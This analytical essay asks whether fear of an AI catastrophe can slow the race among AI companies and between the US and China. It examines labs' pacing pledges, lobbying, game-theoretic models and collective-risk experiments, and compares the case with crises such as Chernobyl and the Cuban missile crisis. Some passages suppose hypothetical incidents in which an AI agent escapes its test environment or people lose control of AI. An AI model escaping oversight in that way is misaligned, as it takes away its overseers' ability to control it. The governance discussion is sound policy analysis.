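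### How much time the delay buys

A delay can be expensive for a company and still do little to slow AI. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports estimates of this effect from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo helped found. The group models AI progress with and without a given measure and compares the dates at which AI reaches milestones such as the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. The figures are medians of wide ranges.

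| Measure | Assumption | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | Other research continues | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before a model is used for research | Kept up throughout the period of rapid acceleration | About 2 weeks until automated AI research, and 4 weeks until automated white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei suggests as law | In force from January 2027 and applied to every improvement | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |

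A six-week pause in pretraining is estimated to delay new capabilities by only a few days, mainly because Anthropic's researchers can go on improving algorithms and the later stages of training. Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the delay. The estimate also covers only when capabilities arrive, whereas Amodei said the purpose of the delay was to improve security and alignment. If the six weeks prevented the theft of an AI model, they would be worth more than three days of extra time.

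Lifland disagrees with Amodei more seriously about how low the risk can go. Amodei writes that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small", and he rarely mentions international coordination in the November essay. Lifland reads this as implying that slowing down within the United States would probably be enough, although Amodei does not say so outright. Lifland thinks very low risk requires many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China.

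The main question is how hard alignment is. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland does not think researchers are only a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI's help. If Amodei is right, a one-year lead could leave time for most of the necessary caution, but if Lifland is right, the leading country would use up its lead long before the problem was solved. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing to it.

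### Building what they fear

The plainest evidence against the companies' sincerity is that they keep developing more powerful AI. In his September essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He also wrote that OpenAI is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it believes this is the only way to remain at the frontier, though greatly accelerating research is not necessarily what the field as a whole should do. Two days later Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was making "strong progress" towards its goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

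OpenAI's stated position has nevertheless moved towards restraint. In June it called for an international body that could slow frontier development when necessary, as Gizmodo reported. In September its chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2026), promised to slow or stop work on systems that the company could not make safe (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, which could loosen as safety methods improve. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it. But they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it, as Constantin points out, so OpenAI could keep to the proposal for a long time without changing anything it does.

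Anthropic calls its strategy a "calculated bet" in a statement quoted by Lawfare. The company argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the frontier. The weak point is the assumption that powerful AI is coming regardless, because Amodei helped start the race. Before founding Anthropic, he helped lead the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and he concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is running two races, one towards safety and one towards superintelligence, and draws its rivals into both.

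A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrates the bet with numbers. Suppose the chance that things go well is 80% if Anthropic builds superintelligence first and 60% if a rival does. By stopping alone, Anthropic would lower the chance from 80% to 60%. This is a good argument as long as Anthropic's presence does not affect the figures. But if competition makes everyone hastier, the chance might be 65% with Anthropic in the lead and 70% if it stopped and rivals no longer had to outrun it. Anthropic should then stop. Nobody knows which numbers are closer to the truth, and a company's leaders are poorly placed to judge, since most of them probably think their company is the careful one.

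### Fear as marketing

Critics of the industry also argue that warnings of catastrophe work as marketing, because saying that a product could end civilisation tells investors that it is extraordinarily powerful. The Decoder noted that in June 2026 Anthropic filed a draft for its flotation, released a powerful new model and published an essay by Amodei on AI's dangers, all within days. Anthropic's warnings did not stop its annualised revenue from reaching $65 billion by August, more than seven times the level at the end of 2025.

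A simpler explanation for that growth is that businesses wanted its coding tools. Some investors make the opposite complaint. Kahn reports that Gavin Baker accused Amodei of turning the public against AI and so feeding the opposition to data centres. If Baker is right, Amodei's warnings hurt his own business, which is evidence that he means them. Amodei replied that the hostility comes mainly from a crisis of trust and the industry's failure so far to deliver the benefits it promised, rather than from warnings. He may be right, but then his warnings do less harm to Anthropic and are weaker evidence of his sincerity.

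### Lobbying and regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* means bending rules to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. David Sacks, a technology investor and formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, says this is Amodei's strategy. He argues that Anthropic uses fear to obtain strict rules that only it can easily follow, and that these rules would eliminate start-ups and freely available models. He adds that a licensing agency would make companies wait for approval of their models and would put the United States at a disadvantage against China.

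Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to design rules that burden frontier companies and spare smaller ones. Many of the laws it has backed exempt developers whose revenue or training spending is below a certain level. Speaking for OpenAI, Lehane likewise says that frontier rules should apply only to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories". These exemptions answer the charge for small start-ups, but less well for a company growing towards the frontier, which would become subject to the full rules just as it began to threaten the leaders. Kahn replies to Sacks that safety rules and competition can coexist, as they do in San Francisco, which regulates its restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000 of them.

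In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models by outside evaluators and for the government to have the power to block models that pose unacceptable risks. He promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's proposals. In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill was much milder than what Amodei had called for. Evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

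This charge is more damaging than the charge of marketing, because it suggests that Anthropic wanted weaker regulation in private than it did in public. The company said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. A sponsor may also circulate a weaker bill than it wants because a stronger one would not pass. In his November essay, Amodei asks for licensed evaluators and says that a federal law should mostly be a floor, which states could exceed. But he wrote that after the leak, so it is poor evidence of what Anthropic would have accepted if the bill had stayed secret.

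The leak fits badly with Sacks's theory, because a company trying to shut out competitors would want strict licensing, and Anthropic's bill had none. Anthropic's lobbying looks more like that of any large firm that expects regulation and wants it to be light. OpenAI, by contrast, endorsed four California AI bills in September, including some that Lehane admitted the company had previously declined to support.

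People can have these motives and still sincerely fear a catastrophe. A drug company can profit from a vaccine and also be right about the disease. But acts that would have been profitable anyway give outsiders little evidence of that fear.

### Whether a company could slow down alone

Companies accused of hypocrisy usually answer, as Stuart Russell did on their behalf, that rivals and investors would punish any company that slowed down alone. The July signatories write of "intense competitive pressure" on both companies and countries. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has made the same argument about China. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

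This is a plausible explanation of why nobody has stopped for a year, but it is less convincing for shorter periods. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused parts of their work in 2026. Both stayed in the race and kept their chief executives, and Anthropic's share price rose. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against profit. Investors and staff can put pressure on a board, as they did in November 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman and had to take him back within days. But that dispute was about whether he had been candid with them, and no chief executive of a frontier company has yet insisted on a long slowdown.

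The argument justifies refusing to stop alone, but a company could still promise to slow down if its rivals did the same. In September, New York legislators asked the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves that outsiders could verify (New York State Assembly, 2026). John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who signed the July letter, also wanted companies to start designing mechanisms for such an agreement before the government got involved. Competition law is an obstacle, because rivals who agree to limit output may be breaking it, and Amodei has asked for a waiver. Altman hinted at a pact with other AI companies in September (Oreskovic, 2026). Later that autumn he was still explaining three competing proposals for pacing to employees, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*.

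One way to tell whether competition is an explanation or a rationalisation is to ask what the person would do without it. The chief executives Russell described would stop, but Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants AI's medical and economic benefits and believes people can build it safely. Competition explains why Anthropic does not slow down more, but it is not his only reason for carrying on. He says the company would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible, but he does not say what evidence would persuade him.

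The first premise of the argument about crises is only that the people building AI believe it *could* cause a catastrophe, and their conduct is compatible with that belief. Someone who puts the risk at 10 or 25%, and thinks their own company reduces it, might behave much as Amodei does, though someone who thought catastrophe nearly certain would not. The evidence that conduct matches stated fears is strongest for the individuals who resigned. It is weaker for the companies, because their biggest sacrifices mostly had commercial reasons as well. So far, fear has changed what the companies ask of governments more than what they are willing to do on their own.

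## Why shared fear is not enough and what a crisis can change

Two governments can both fear an AI catastrophe and still race, because each has to guess what the other will do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes two versions of this problem. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. In an *assurance game*, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but races if it expects the other to race. The American political scientist Robert Jervis analysed rivalry between states in both ways in 1978, as Dasdan (2026) recounts in *The Tragedy of Productivity*. Which version the United States and China are in depends partly on how dangerous they think AI is, and a crisis could change their view.

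### Two states that race or hold back

Imagine that two rival states each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to race towards more powerful AI or hold back. A state that races alone gains an advantage worth 4, and its rival loses 4. If both race, neither gets ahead. Each state would lose 20 in a catastrophe, whichever of them caused it. The numbers are arbitrary, and only their relative sizes matter.

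Suppose both governments believe the risk of catastrophe is 5% if one of them races and 6% if both do. A lone racer then expects to lose 5% of 20, or 1, which reduces its gain from 4 to 3. Its rival also expects to lose 1, in addition to the 4 it loses by not racing. If both race, each expects to lose 6% of 20, or 1.2. The table compares these results with those for governments that believe the risks are 25% and 30%.

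| What the states do | Believed risks of 5% and 6% | Believed risks of 25% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 each | 0 each |
| One races | 3 for the racer, −5 for the other | −1 for the racer, −9 for the other |
| Both race | −1.2 each | −6 each |

With the smaller risks, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If its rival holds back, a state gets 3 by racing and 0 by holding back, and if its rival races, it loses 1.2 by racing and 5 by holding back. So both race and lose 1.2, though both would get 0 if they held back. Promising each other to hold back would not help on its own, because each would gain by breaking its promise.

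With the larger risks, a state whose rival holds back would lose 1 by racing, so it prefers to hold back too. But if its rival races, it loses 6 by racing and 9 by holding back, so it prefers to race. Greater fear has turned the dilemma into a problem of trust, in which neither government wants to cheat but each may still race because it doubts the other.

How much trust the two governments need depends on how large they believe the risks are. With the same risks of 25% and 30%, a government is better off holding back only if it thinks its rival is at least 75% likely to do the same. If they believed the risks were 35% and 40%, a 50% chance would be enough. More fear therefore makes restraint easier, and in this respect the result fits Sundar Pichai's prediction that humanity would rally as the danger grew.

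But a government that is sure its rival will race cares only about how much its own racing would *add* to the risk. In the example, joining the race raises the risk from 25% to 30%. That is a loss of 1, compared with a loss of 4 from falling behind. The government would hold back whatever its rival did only if joining added more than 20 percentage points. Leaders who believe the other side will cause the catastrophe anyway have little reason to stop, however frightened they are.

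### What the example leaves out

Governments may disagree about the danger. Suppose one believes the smaller risks and the other believes the larger ones. The unworried government races whatever the other does. The worried one foresees this, prefers losing 6 to losing 9, and races as well. To avoid a race, both governments have to become afraid, and each has to know that the other is afraid.

The advantage from winning may also be much larger than 4. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) discuss the belief that the first country to build AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks could dominate the world. If the advantage were worth 10, a lone racer facing a 25% risk would still expect a net gain of 5, and racing would again always be the better choice. They quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors that officials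 might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was falling behind.

The effect of a crisis is hard to predict because the same event can raise governments' estimates of both the danger of AI and its value as a weapon. If an AI system shut down a country's power grid for a week, governments would learn that such systems are dangerous and that they make effective weapons.

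Mistaken beliefs about a rival matter more once both sides are afraid. They can cause a race in an assurance game, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each state races whatever it believes about the other. Rendall and colleagues think it is far from clear that China is racing to superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations associated with the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that it is. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, so if he is right, some of the companies that complain about competitive pressure have helped to create it. But the evidence is mostly about what China says and does in public, and a government racing in secret might look much the same. Rendall and colleagues add that China may start racing if it comes to believe that the United States already is.

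More than two actors have to hold back. Rendall and colleagues report that a 2020 survey found 72 projects in 37 countries that aimed at general AI. Very few could afford to train a frontier model today, but even a small group might not all hold back. If ten developers each had a 95% chance of holding back, independently of one another, all ten would do so only about 60% of the time. They would also disagree about what is safe. Even if each acted responsibly by its own standards, the least cautious would set the level of risk for everybody.

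Unlike the two states in the example, real rivals meet again and can punish each other. With the smaller risks, a state that breaks a promise gains 3 once. If its rival then races in every later round, each loses 1.2 a round, so three more rounds wipe out the gain. Dasdan notes that the threat of punishment deters cheating only if the players are patient enough and can detect and punish it. An AI race may meet neither condition, because a government can hide a training run more easily than a missile silo, and a state that expects recursive self-improvement to give it a permanent lead does not expect a later round.

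Dasdan concludes that AI has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, and ranks it above climate change and nuclear weapons on a rule-of-thumb index of how hard such problems are to solve. The conclusion holds only if racing is each competitor's best choice whatever the others do, and greater fear could change that.

### Experiments with a shared danger

Researchers have tested how danger affects cooperation by having groups play games for real money. Manfred Milinski, a German biologist, and his colleagues published the best-known experiment in 2008. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes its rules and reports a partial replication by other researchers. Six players started with €40 each and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120 by the end, the players kept whatever they had not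 contributed. If it fell short, they had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of losing all their remaining money, depending on the group. Ten groups played at each risk level.

None of the groups facing a 10% risk reached the target. One of ten did at 50%, and five of ten did at 90%. At 10%, a fair share of the target was €20, while a player who gave nothing could expect to lose only €4, so those failures are not evidence of mistrust. At 50%, contributing a fair share and giving nothing were equally good on average. Paying was clearly better for the group only at 90%, and half the groups still failed. This fits the worked example, where a large enough danger makes success possible but not certain.

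Szekely, Lipari and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, ran a longer version with 286 people in Spain, only half of them students, who played online once a day for four weeks. Participants joined a new group of six each day and could not talk to one another. Groups reached the target 75% of the time when the risk of losing everything was 90%, and 48% of the time when it was 60%. This confirms that people cooperate more when the danger is greater, even among strangers, but a 60% chance of losing everything was still not enough for about half of the groups.

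The team repeated the experiment in June 2020 with 293 new people to see whether living through Covid-19 had made people more cooperative. Overall, it had not. *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* (Vriens, Szekely and colleagues, 2024) reports that groups reached the target 63% of the time, compared with 62% before the pandemic. Participants who began with the lower risk did better than in 2018, but those who began with the higher risk did worse. Average contributions had already been close to the necessary level, so there was limited room for improvement. Still, the result counts against the idea that a disaster makes people more cooperative in general, even about unrelated dangers.

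Other work on shocks has similar findings. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* (2024) briefly reviews experiments in which an outside event, such as extreme weather, hits a resource that a group shares. All but one found that cooperation fell. In the exception, two groups played against each other, which is closer to the position of rival states, but a single study is weak evidence.

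### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to pay to be safe, but nobody knows how capable an AI system must become before people lose control of it, or how much caution would prevent that. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied how this kind of ignorance affects cooperation, using a game designed with climate change in mind, though they did not tell the players so.

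Barrett and Dannenberg ran two studies. In the first, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), they divided 400 students at a German university into 40 groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip bought earned each member of the group €0.05, but if the group bought too few, each member lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, neither of which was binding. The second study, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), varied how precisely the players knew the number of chips needed to avoid the loss.

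| Chips needed to avoid the loss | Groups that bought enough to be certain of safety |
|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 |
| Exactly 150, but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 |
| Somewhere from 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 |
| Somewhere from 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 |
| Somewhere from 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 |
| Somewhere from 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 |

Players coped well when they did not know how large the loss would be, but badly when they did not know the threshold that would trigger it. The reason is how much a player gained by buying an additional expensive chip, which cost €1. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the chip reduced the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That was worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the €0.05 that every chip earned, so the buyer lost €0.80 even though the group as a whole gained €2. When the range was only ten chips wide, the same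 chip cut the risk by ten points and was worth €1.55 to its buyer.

Barrett and Dannenberg calculated that players face an assurance game when the range is narrower than about 16 chips and a prisoner's dilemma when it is wider. The groups behaved much as this predicts. When the range was 145 to 155, six of the ten groups fell short of certain safety, but all six still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. When the range was ten chips wider, every group suffered the loss.

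Uncertainty about the threshold also changed how players used their pledges. When they knew the threshold, 98% contributed at least what they had pledged. When it could be anywhere from 100 to 200, 82% contributed less than they had pledged, and many had made their proposals and pledges mainly to encourage others to contribute. In each of the two failures with a known threshold of 150, a single player had given far less than he or she had pledged, which shows that one person can make a group of ten miss an outcome they all want.

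The two studies have identical results for the two extreme cases, including the share of broken pledges, so these results probably come from the same games. They should count as one finding until other researchers replicate it.

Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, came close to doing that. Their experiment also resembles a warning shot, because some groups learned more about the danger halfway through. They put 240 people at an Australian university into groups of six, again for ten rounds. Some groups knew they needed $120, while the others knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range to $84–156 or $108–132.

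Groups that knew the threshold had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss, compared with 42% for groups that never learned more than the widest range. The vaguer warning didn't help, with groups that received it having a 38% chance, while the precise warning raised the chance to 61%. Contributions clearly rose after the precise warning, but with only ten groups in each condition, the improvement in avoiding the loss could be random. Even after the precise warning, most groups stopped at around $120, when about $2 more from each player would have made them completely safe.

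Not knowing the threshold did less harm here than in Barrett and Dannenberg's games, where almost no group that faced the widest range of possible thresholds had any chance of avoiding catastrophe. This is partly because the range here started at zero, so every dollar reduced the risk. A group of students that bought 80 chips in Barrett and Dannenberg's games did not reduce the risk at all, because the threshold was at least 100.

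An AI incident would resemble the precise warning only if it showed fairly exactly where the danger begins, and most would not. Suppose an AI agent escaped and engineers shut it down within a day. Governments would learn that such systems can escape, but not how much more capable the next one could be before nobody could stop it. Some would even take the shutdown as evidence that they could safely build more capable systems. So an incident could greatly increase fear without removing the uncertainty that makes each state's own sacrifice look pointless.

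If there is no clear natural threshold, Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that countries create their own incentive to cooperate. They can restrict trade with states that stay out of an agreement, as the treaty that protects the ozone layer does. In the worked example with the smaller risks, a penalty of 4 on a state that races alone would turn its gain of 3 into a loss of 1. The penalty has the same effect as raising the believed risk to 25%, and it does not depend on anyone's p(doom). But it requires an agreement and a way to catch cheats, and a crisis might make governments willing to accept both.

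### What players in a laboratory can show about states

According to the Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?*, Milinski grants that a climate summit is far more complicated than his game but believes the game represents the basic interaction correctly. The incentives in these experiments are small but real. The main patterns have also appeared in Germany, Spain and Australia, and among non-students. In *Cooperative climate action under background risk* (2025), average contributions again slightly exceeded a known target of 120 in all three conditions.

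Still, the laboratory experiments leave out much of what makes coordination on AI hard. The players all lose together, and none of them can use the money they save to dominate the others. The experimenter tells them the risk, and everyone believes it. The risk also stays the same however the players behave, whereas *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* (2024) points out that outside the laboratory, perceptions of risk change as countries change their policies. A government that adopts safety rules may later feel safe enough to relax them.

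Unlike the players, states can also inspect each other's sites, impose sanctions, offer payments and negotiate for months. Even limited communication helps. In one experiment that Hurlstone and colleagues describe, software forced three of the six players to pay the maximum for three rounds while the others paid nothing, and this unfair pattern tended to persist. When players could announce what they meant to give, those who had paid nothing often offered to make up the difference, and far more groups succeeded. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) found that messages about players' mood and expectations improved results even in culturally mixed groups. But the messages had no effect on committed free riders, and one free rider can be enough to make an agreement fail.

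Because the laboratory removes both obstacles and tools, we can't infer the odds for Washington and Beijing from a success rate of 50% or 80%. The comparisons between conditions are more useful. Larger risks, communication and a clearly known threshold all helped. None of these depends much on who the players are, so they probably matter for governments too.

### From shock to decision

A crisis changes not only how leaders estimate a risk but also what they spend their time on, who has the authority to act and which proposals seem reasonable. The American political scientist Thomas Birkland developed the idea of the *focusing event*, a sudden, rare event that causes harm or reveals the possibility of worse harm to come. Officials and the public learn of it at about the same time, so those who benefit from the existing arrangements have no time to play the problem down. Groups that wanted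 change but could not get a hearing then have a chance to be heard.

Some AI incidents may not work this way. If a model escapes from its test environment, its developer will probably know first, and can investigate and decide what to say before anyone else finds out. A disaster in a hospital or a power grid is much harder to keep private. The incidents that make AI a higher political priority may therefore be the most visible ones, not necessarily those that reveal the most about losing control of AI.

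Once people are paying attention, they look for someone to blame. Blaming a rival state can make cooperation less likely than it was before the crisis. In the example with risks of 25% and 30%, two governments would hold back if each were 80% confident that the other would too. If an incident lowered that confidence to 50% but left their fear unchanged, both would race.

Blame also influences which solution people choose, but the solution usually has to exist already. In the 1980s the political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three mostly separate streams: problems that people notice, proposals that experts and campaigners have developed, and political conditions such as elections and the public mood. When the streams meet, a *policy window* opens. Advocates often have a proposal long before the crisis that makes it popular, and spend years waiting for a problem to attach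 it to. This explains how governments can act within weeks of a disaster, and why they sometimes adopt a measure that has little to do with what went wrong.

Someone must then have the power to decide. Chatham House observes that authority tends to concentrate temporarily in a crisis, which lets officials or technical experts act where opponents could normally block them. If people dispute that authority, the response stalls. Crises change national rules more easily than international ones partly because a president or a central bank may have emergency powers at home, while nobody has such powers over both the United States and China.

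International action therefore depends heavily on the treaties, forums and contacts that already exist. Crises speed up the use of these mechanisms but rarely create them, according to Chatham House. Ilan Kelman, who studies disasters at University College London, reached a similar conclusion about *disaster diplomacy*, the hope that a shared disaster will bring enemies together. He found that disasters can speed up diplomacy already under way but seldom start it. For example, relations between Turkey and Greece improved quickly after earthquakes struck both countries in 1999, but their foreign ministers had begun a dialogue before the first earthquake.

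Kelman's cases are mostly natural disasters, for which neither side can be blamed. Someone can be to blame for an AI incident, so his finding may be too optimistic for AI. On the other hand, cooperation between countries might make an AI catastrophe less likely. That gives governments a reason to cooperate that Turkey and Greece did not have, because cooperating could not make earthquakes less likely.

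### How long the opening lasts

Public attention fades even when the danger remains. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which the public becomes alarmed and eager for a solution, then realises how much it would cost and gradually loses interest. Chatham House adds that opportunities for change end when political constraints return, when groups that lost influence reorganise, or when another crisis draws attention away. In Kelman's cases, a disaster generally influenced diplomacy for weeks or months before other concerns mattered more, while negotiating a treaty usually takes years.

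The Spanish experiments show, on a small scale, how long people stay cautious after a danger recedes. The researchers lowered the risk from 90% to 60% after two weeks. Szekely and colleagues found that in 2018 people kept contributing more than others had at the same lower risk, though their contributions fell by about a third of a point a day. They had got used to cooperating and expected others to continue. The researchers suggest adding some means of enforcement when this habit starts to weaken.

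Vriens and colleagues found that the habit did not last during the pandemic. Average contributions fell at once to about 45 points, below the average of 50 per player needed for the group to be safe. Only 31% of groups in this position reached the target, compared with 47% in 2018. The researchers speculate that people had learned from Covid-19 to drop precautions when the risk falls, but they could not test this.

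Neither experiment measured political attention, but the risk had actually fallen in both. Even so, a 60% chance of losing everything was still high. After an AI incident, the visible danger could fade as soon as engineers shut the system down, even while developers trained more capable ones. Chatham House argues that lasting reform needs people who use the opportunity to build coalitions and give powerful groups a reason to keep the new rules. A safety inspectorate with its own budget, for instance, would employ staff to keep watching for the danger after others had stopped.

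## Crises that were followed by international agreements

People who expect a crisis to unite governments often point to Chernobyl, the Cuban missile crisis, the hole in the ozone layer or the financial crisis of 2007–08. Each time, governments that distrusted or competed with one another reached an agreement within about two and a half years. An agreement that follows a disaster may already have been under way, and these cases can show how much the crisis contributed. They cannot show how often crises lead to agreement, because the list leaves out the crises that did not.

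### Chernobyl

A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident two days later, after monitors in Sweden detected the fallout. The statement was four sentences long, and the state news agency followed it with a list of nuclear mishaps in the United States, according to The Cipher Brief. Five months after the explosion, the Soviet Union and its Cold War rivals adopted two treaties on nuclear accidents.

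The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, organised the negotiations. According to the agency's official history, Fischer's *History of the IAEA*, its director general, Hans Blix, went to Moscow in early May and became the first foreigner to inspect the site, which he viewed from the air. In May and June the agency's board approved the drafting of two conventions. Experts from 62 countries finished both drafts within five weeks, by mid-August, according to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*. A special session of the agency's members adopted them on 26 September, which Fischer calls a speed record for agreements between governments.

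The first convention requires a state to notify others "forthwith" of a nuclear accident that could spread dangerous radiation across its borders. The second sets out how states can ask for and offer help. Both are binding agreements, the third of the four grades of coordination, but neither requires safer reactors.

Even the duty to notify has a large gap, because Article 1 of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law) covers only releases that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State", and the country that had the accident decides which releases qualify. After Chernobyl, the Soviet Union denied that the release had harmed anyone abroad. The lawyer Norbert Pelzer concludes in *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, 2006) that if the convention had already existed,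 the Soviet Union could probably have stayed silent without breaking it. The convention on assistance is weaker still. The IAEA's draft would have obliged states to use their "best endeavours" to help, but the final text obliges them only to decide promptly whether they can.

The negotiators worked fast partly because they could build on earlier work. In 1963, four Nordic countries had signed an agreement with the IAEA on mutual help after radiation accidents. After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States asked for a wider convention. Officials thought a treaty would take too long, so they first wrote voluntary guidelines, which the IAEA issued in 1984 and 1985. The negotiators drew on these guidelines in their 1986 drafts. Without Chernobyl, governments would probably have left the guidelines voluntary for years.

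Soviet politics mattered as much as the Chernobyl accident. According to the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, the two superpowers stopped exchanging information on nuclear safety after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and resumed only after Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in 1985. *Mr Renton's Call on Dr Hans Blix* (Henderson, 1986) records Blix telling a British minister in November 1986 that the Soviet willingness to cooperate would not have existed even three years earlier. Cold War tensions had already begun to ease before the disaster, though Wilkinson and colleagues say it forced a degree of cooperation that those tensions had blocked.

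In his *Letter from Mr. M. Gorbachev* (1986) to Blix, Gorbachev proposed the notification system and the mechanism for assistance, and also argued that Chernobyl was a reason to ban nuclear weapons tests. The first two proposals became treaties within months, but the United States refused the test ban. All three proposals followed the same disaster, but a ban would have made the United States give up tests it still wanted to conduct, while a duty to report accidents required it to give up almost nothing. The conventions also didn't threaten any country's nuclear power stations. Blix said in September that there was "no mood of dismantling nuclear power" among the agency's 113 members, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986).

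Rules on how to run reactors took another eight years. The IAEA's staff had argued for a safety convention since the 1960s, but governments had ignored them. Germany's environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, revived the idea in the early 1990s, after the Soviet bloc had collapsed and while Western governments were worrying about its ageing reactors. States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994. It requires them to set up an independent regulator, review every civilian nuclear power plant and, as soon as practically possible, close any plant they cannot make safe. The drafters declined to make the IAEA's detailed technical standards compulsory.

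The convention has no penalties. Each country reports on its own plants about every three years, and the other members question it. Lawyers at the IAEA argue in the same 2006 volume that this has worked better than sceptics predicted. By 2005 every state with an operating nuclear power plant had joined, and many had begun to publish their reports. The members also concluded that year that every country attending the review was complying, but this is weaker evidence because they were judging one another in private. Voluntary measures may have done more than the convention. Fischer reports that by the end of 1995 all but three of the IAEA's members with working power reactors had hosted a team of its experts to review safety at a plant.

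After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Russia and Switzerland proposed making the IAEA's reviews and standards compulsory, but China, India and the United States rejected this as an intrusion on their sovereignty, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2015). Switzerland later proposed an amendment on plant safety, but the members could not agree on it and adopted a declaration instead (IAEA, 2015). Diplomats quoted by Swissinfo said that American and Russian envoys had worked together against the Swiss plan, even though the crisis in Ukraine had brought their relations to a post-Cold War low.

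### The Cuban missile crisis

On 14 October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade eight days later, and for most of a week both governments thought nuclear war was possible. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and secretly to remove American missiles from Turkey.

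During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev struggled to reach each other. Diplomats had to encode, transmit and translate each letter, which took hours, and Khrushchev had his final answer read out on Radio Moscow to save time. On 20 June 1963 the American and Soviet governments signed a memorandum that set up a direct link, the "hotline". It was a teleprinter line, not the red telephone people often imagine, and it started working that August. Leaders first used it in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967.

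American diplomats had already proposed faster communications in April 1962, as part of a disarmament plan, but no agreement followed. The crisis showed both leaders that they needed a faster way to reach each other. A direct link was cheap and helped both sides equally, and neither had to trust the other to benefit from it. This agreement is easier to trace to a crisis than any of the others. It is also one of the least demanding, since the two governments promised only to keep the line open and deliver messages promptly.

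The Partial Test Ban Treaty has a longer history. In March 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban in October 1958. They also stopped testing, until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. The main obstacle was underground tests, which scientists could not always tell apart from earthquakes using instruments alone. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviets regarded inspectors as spies.

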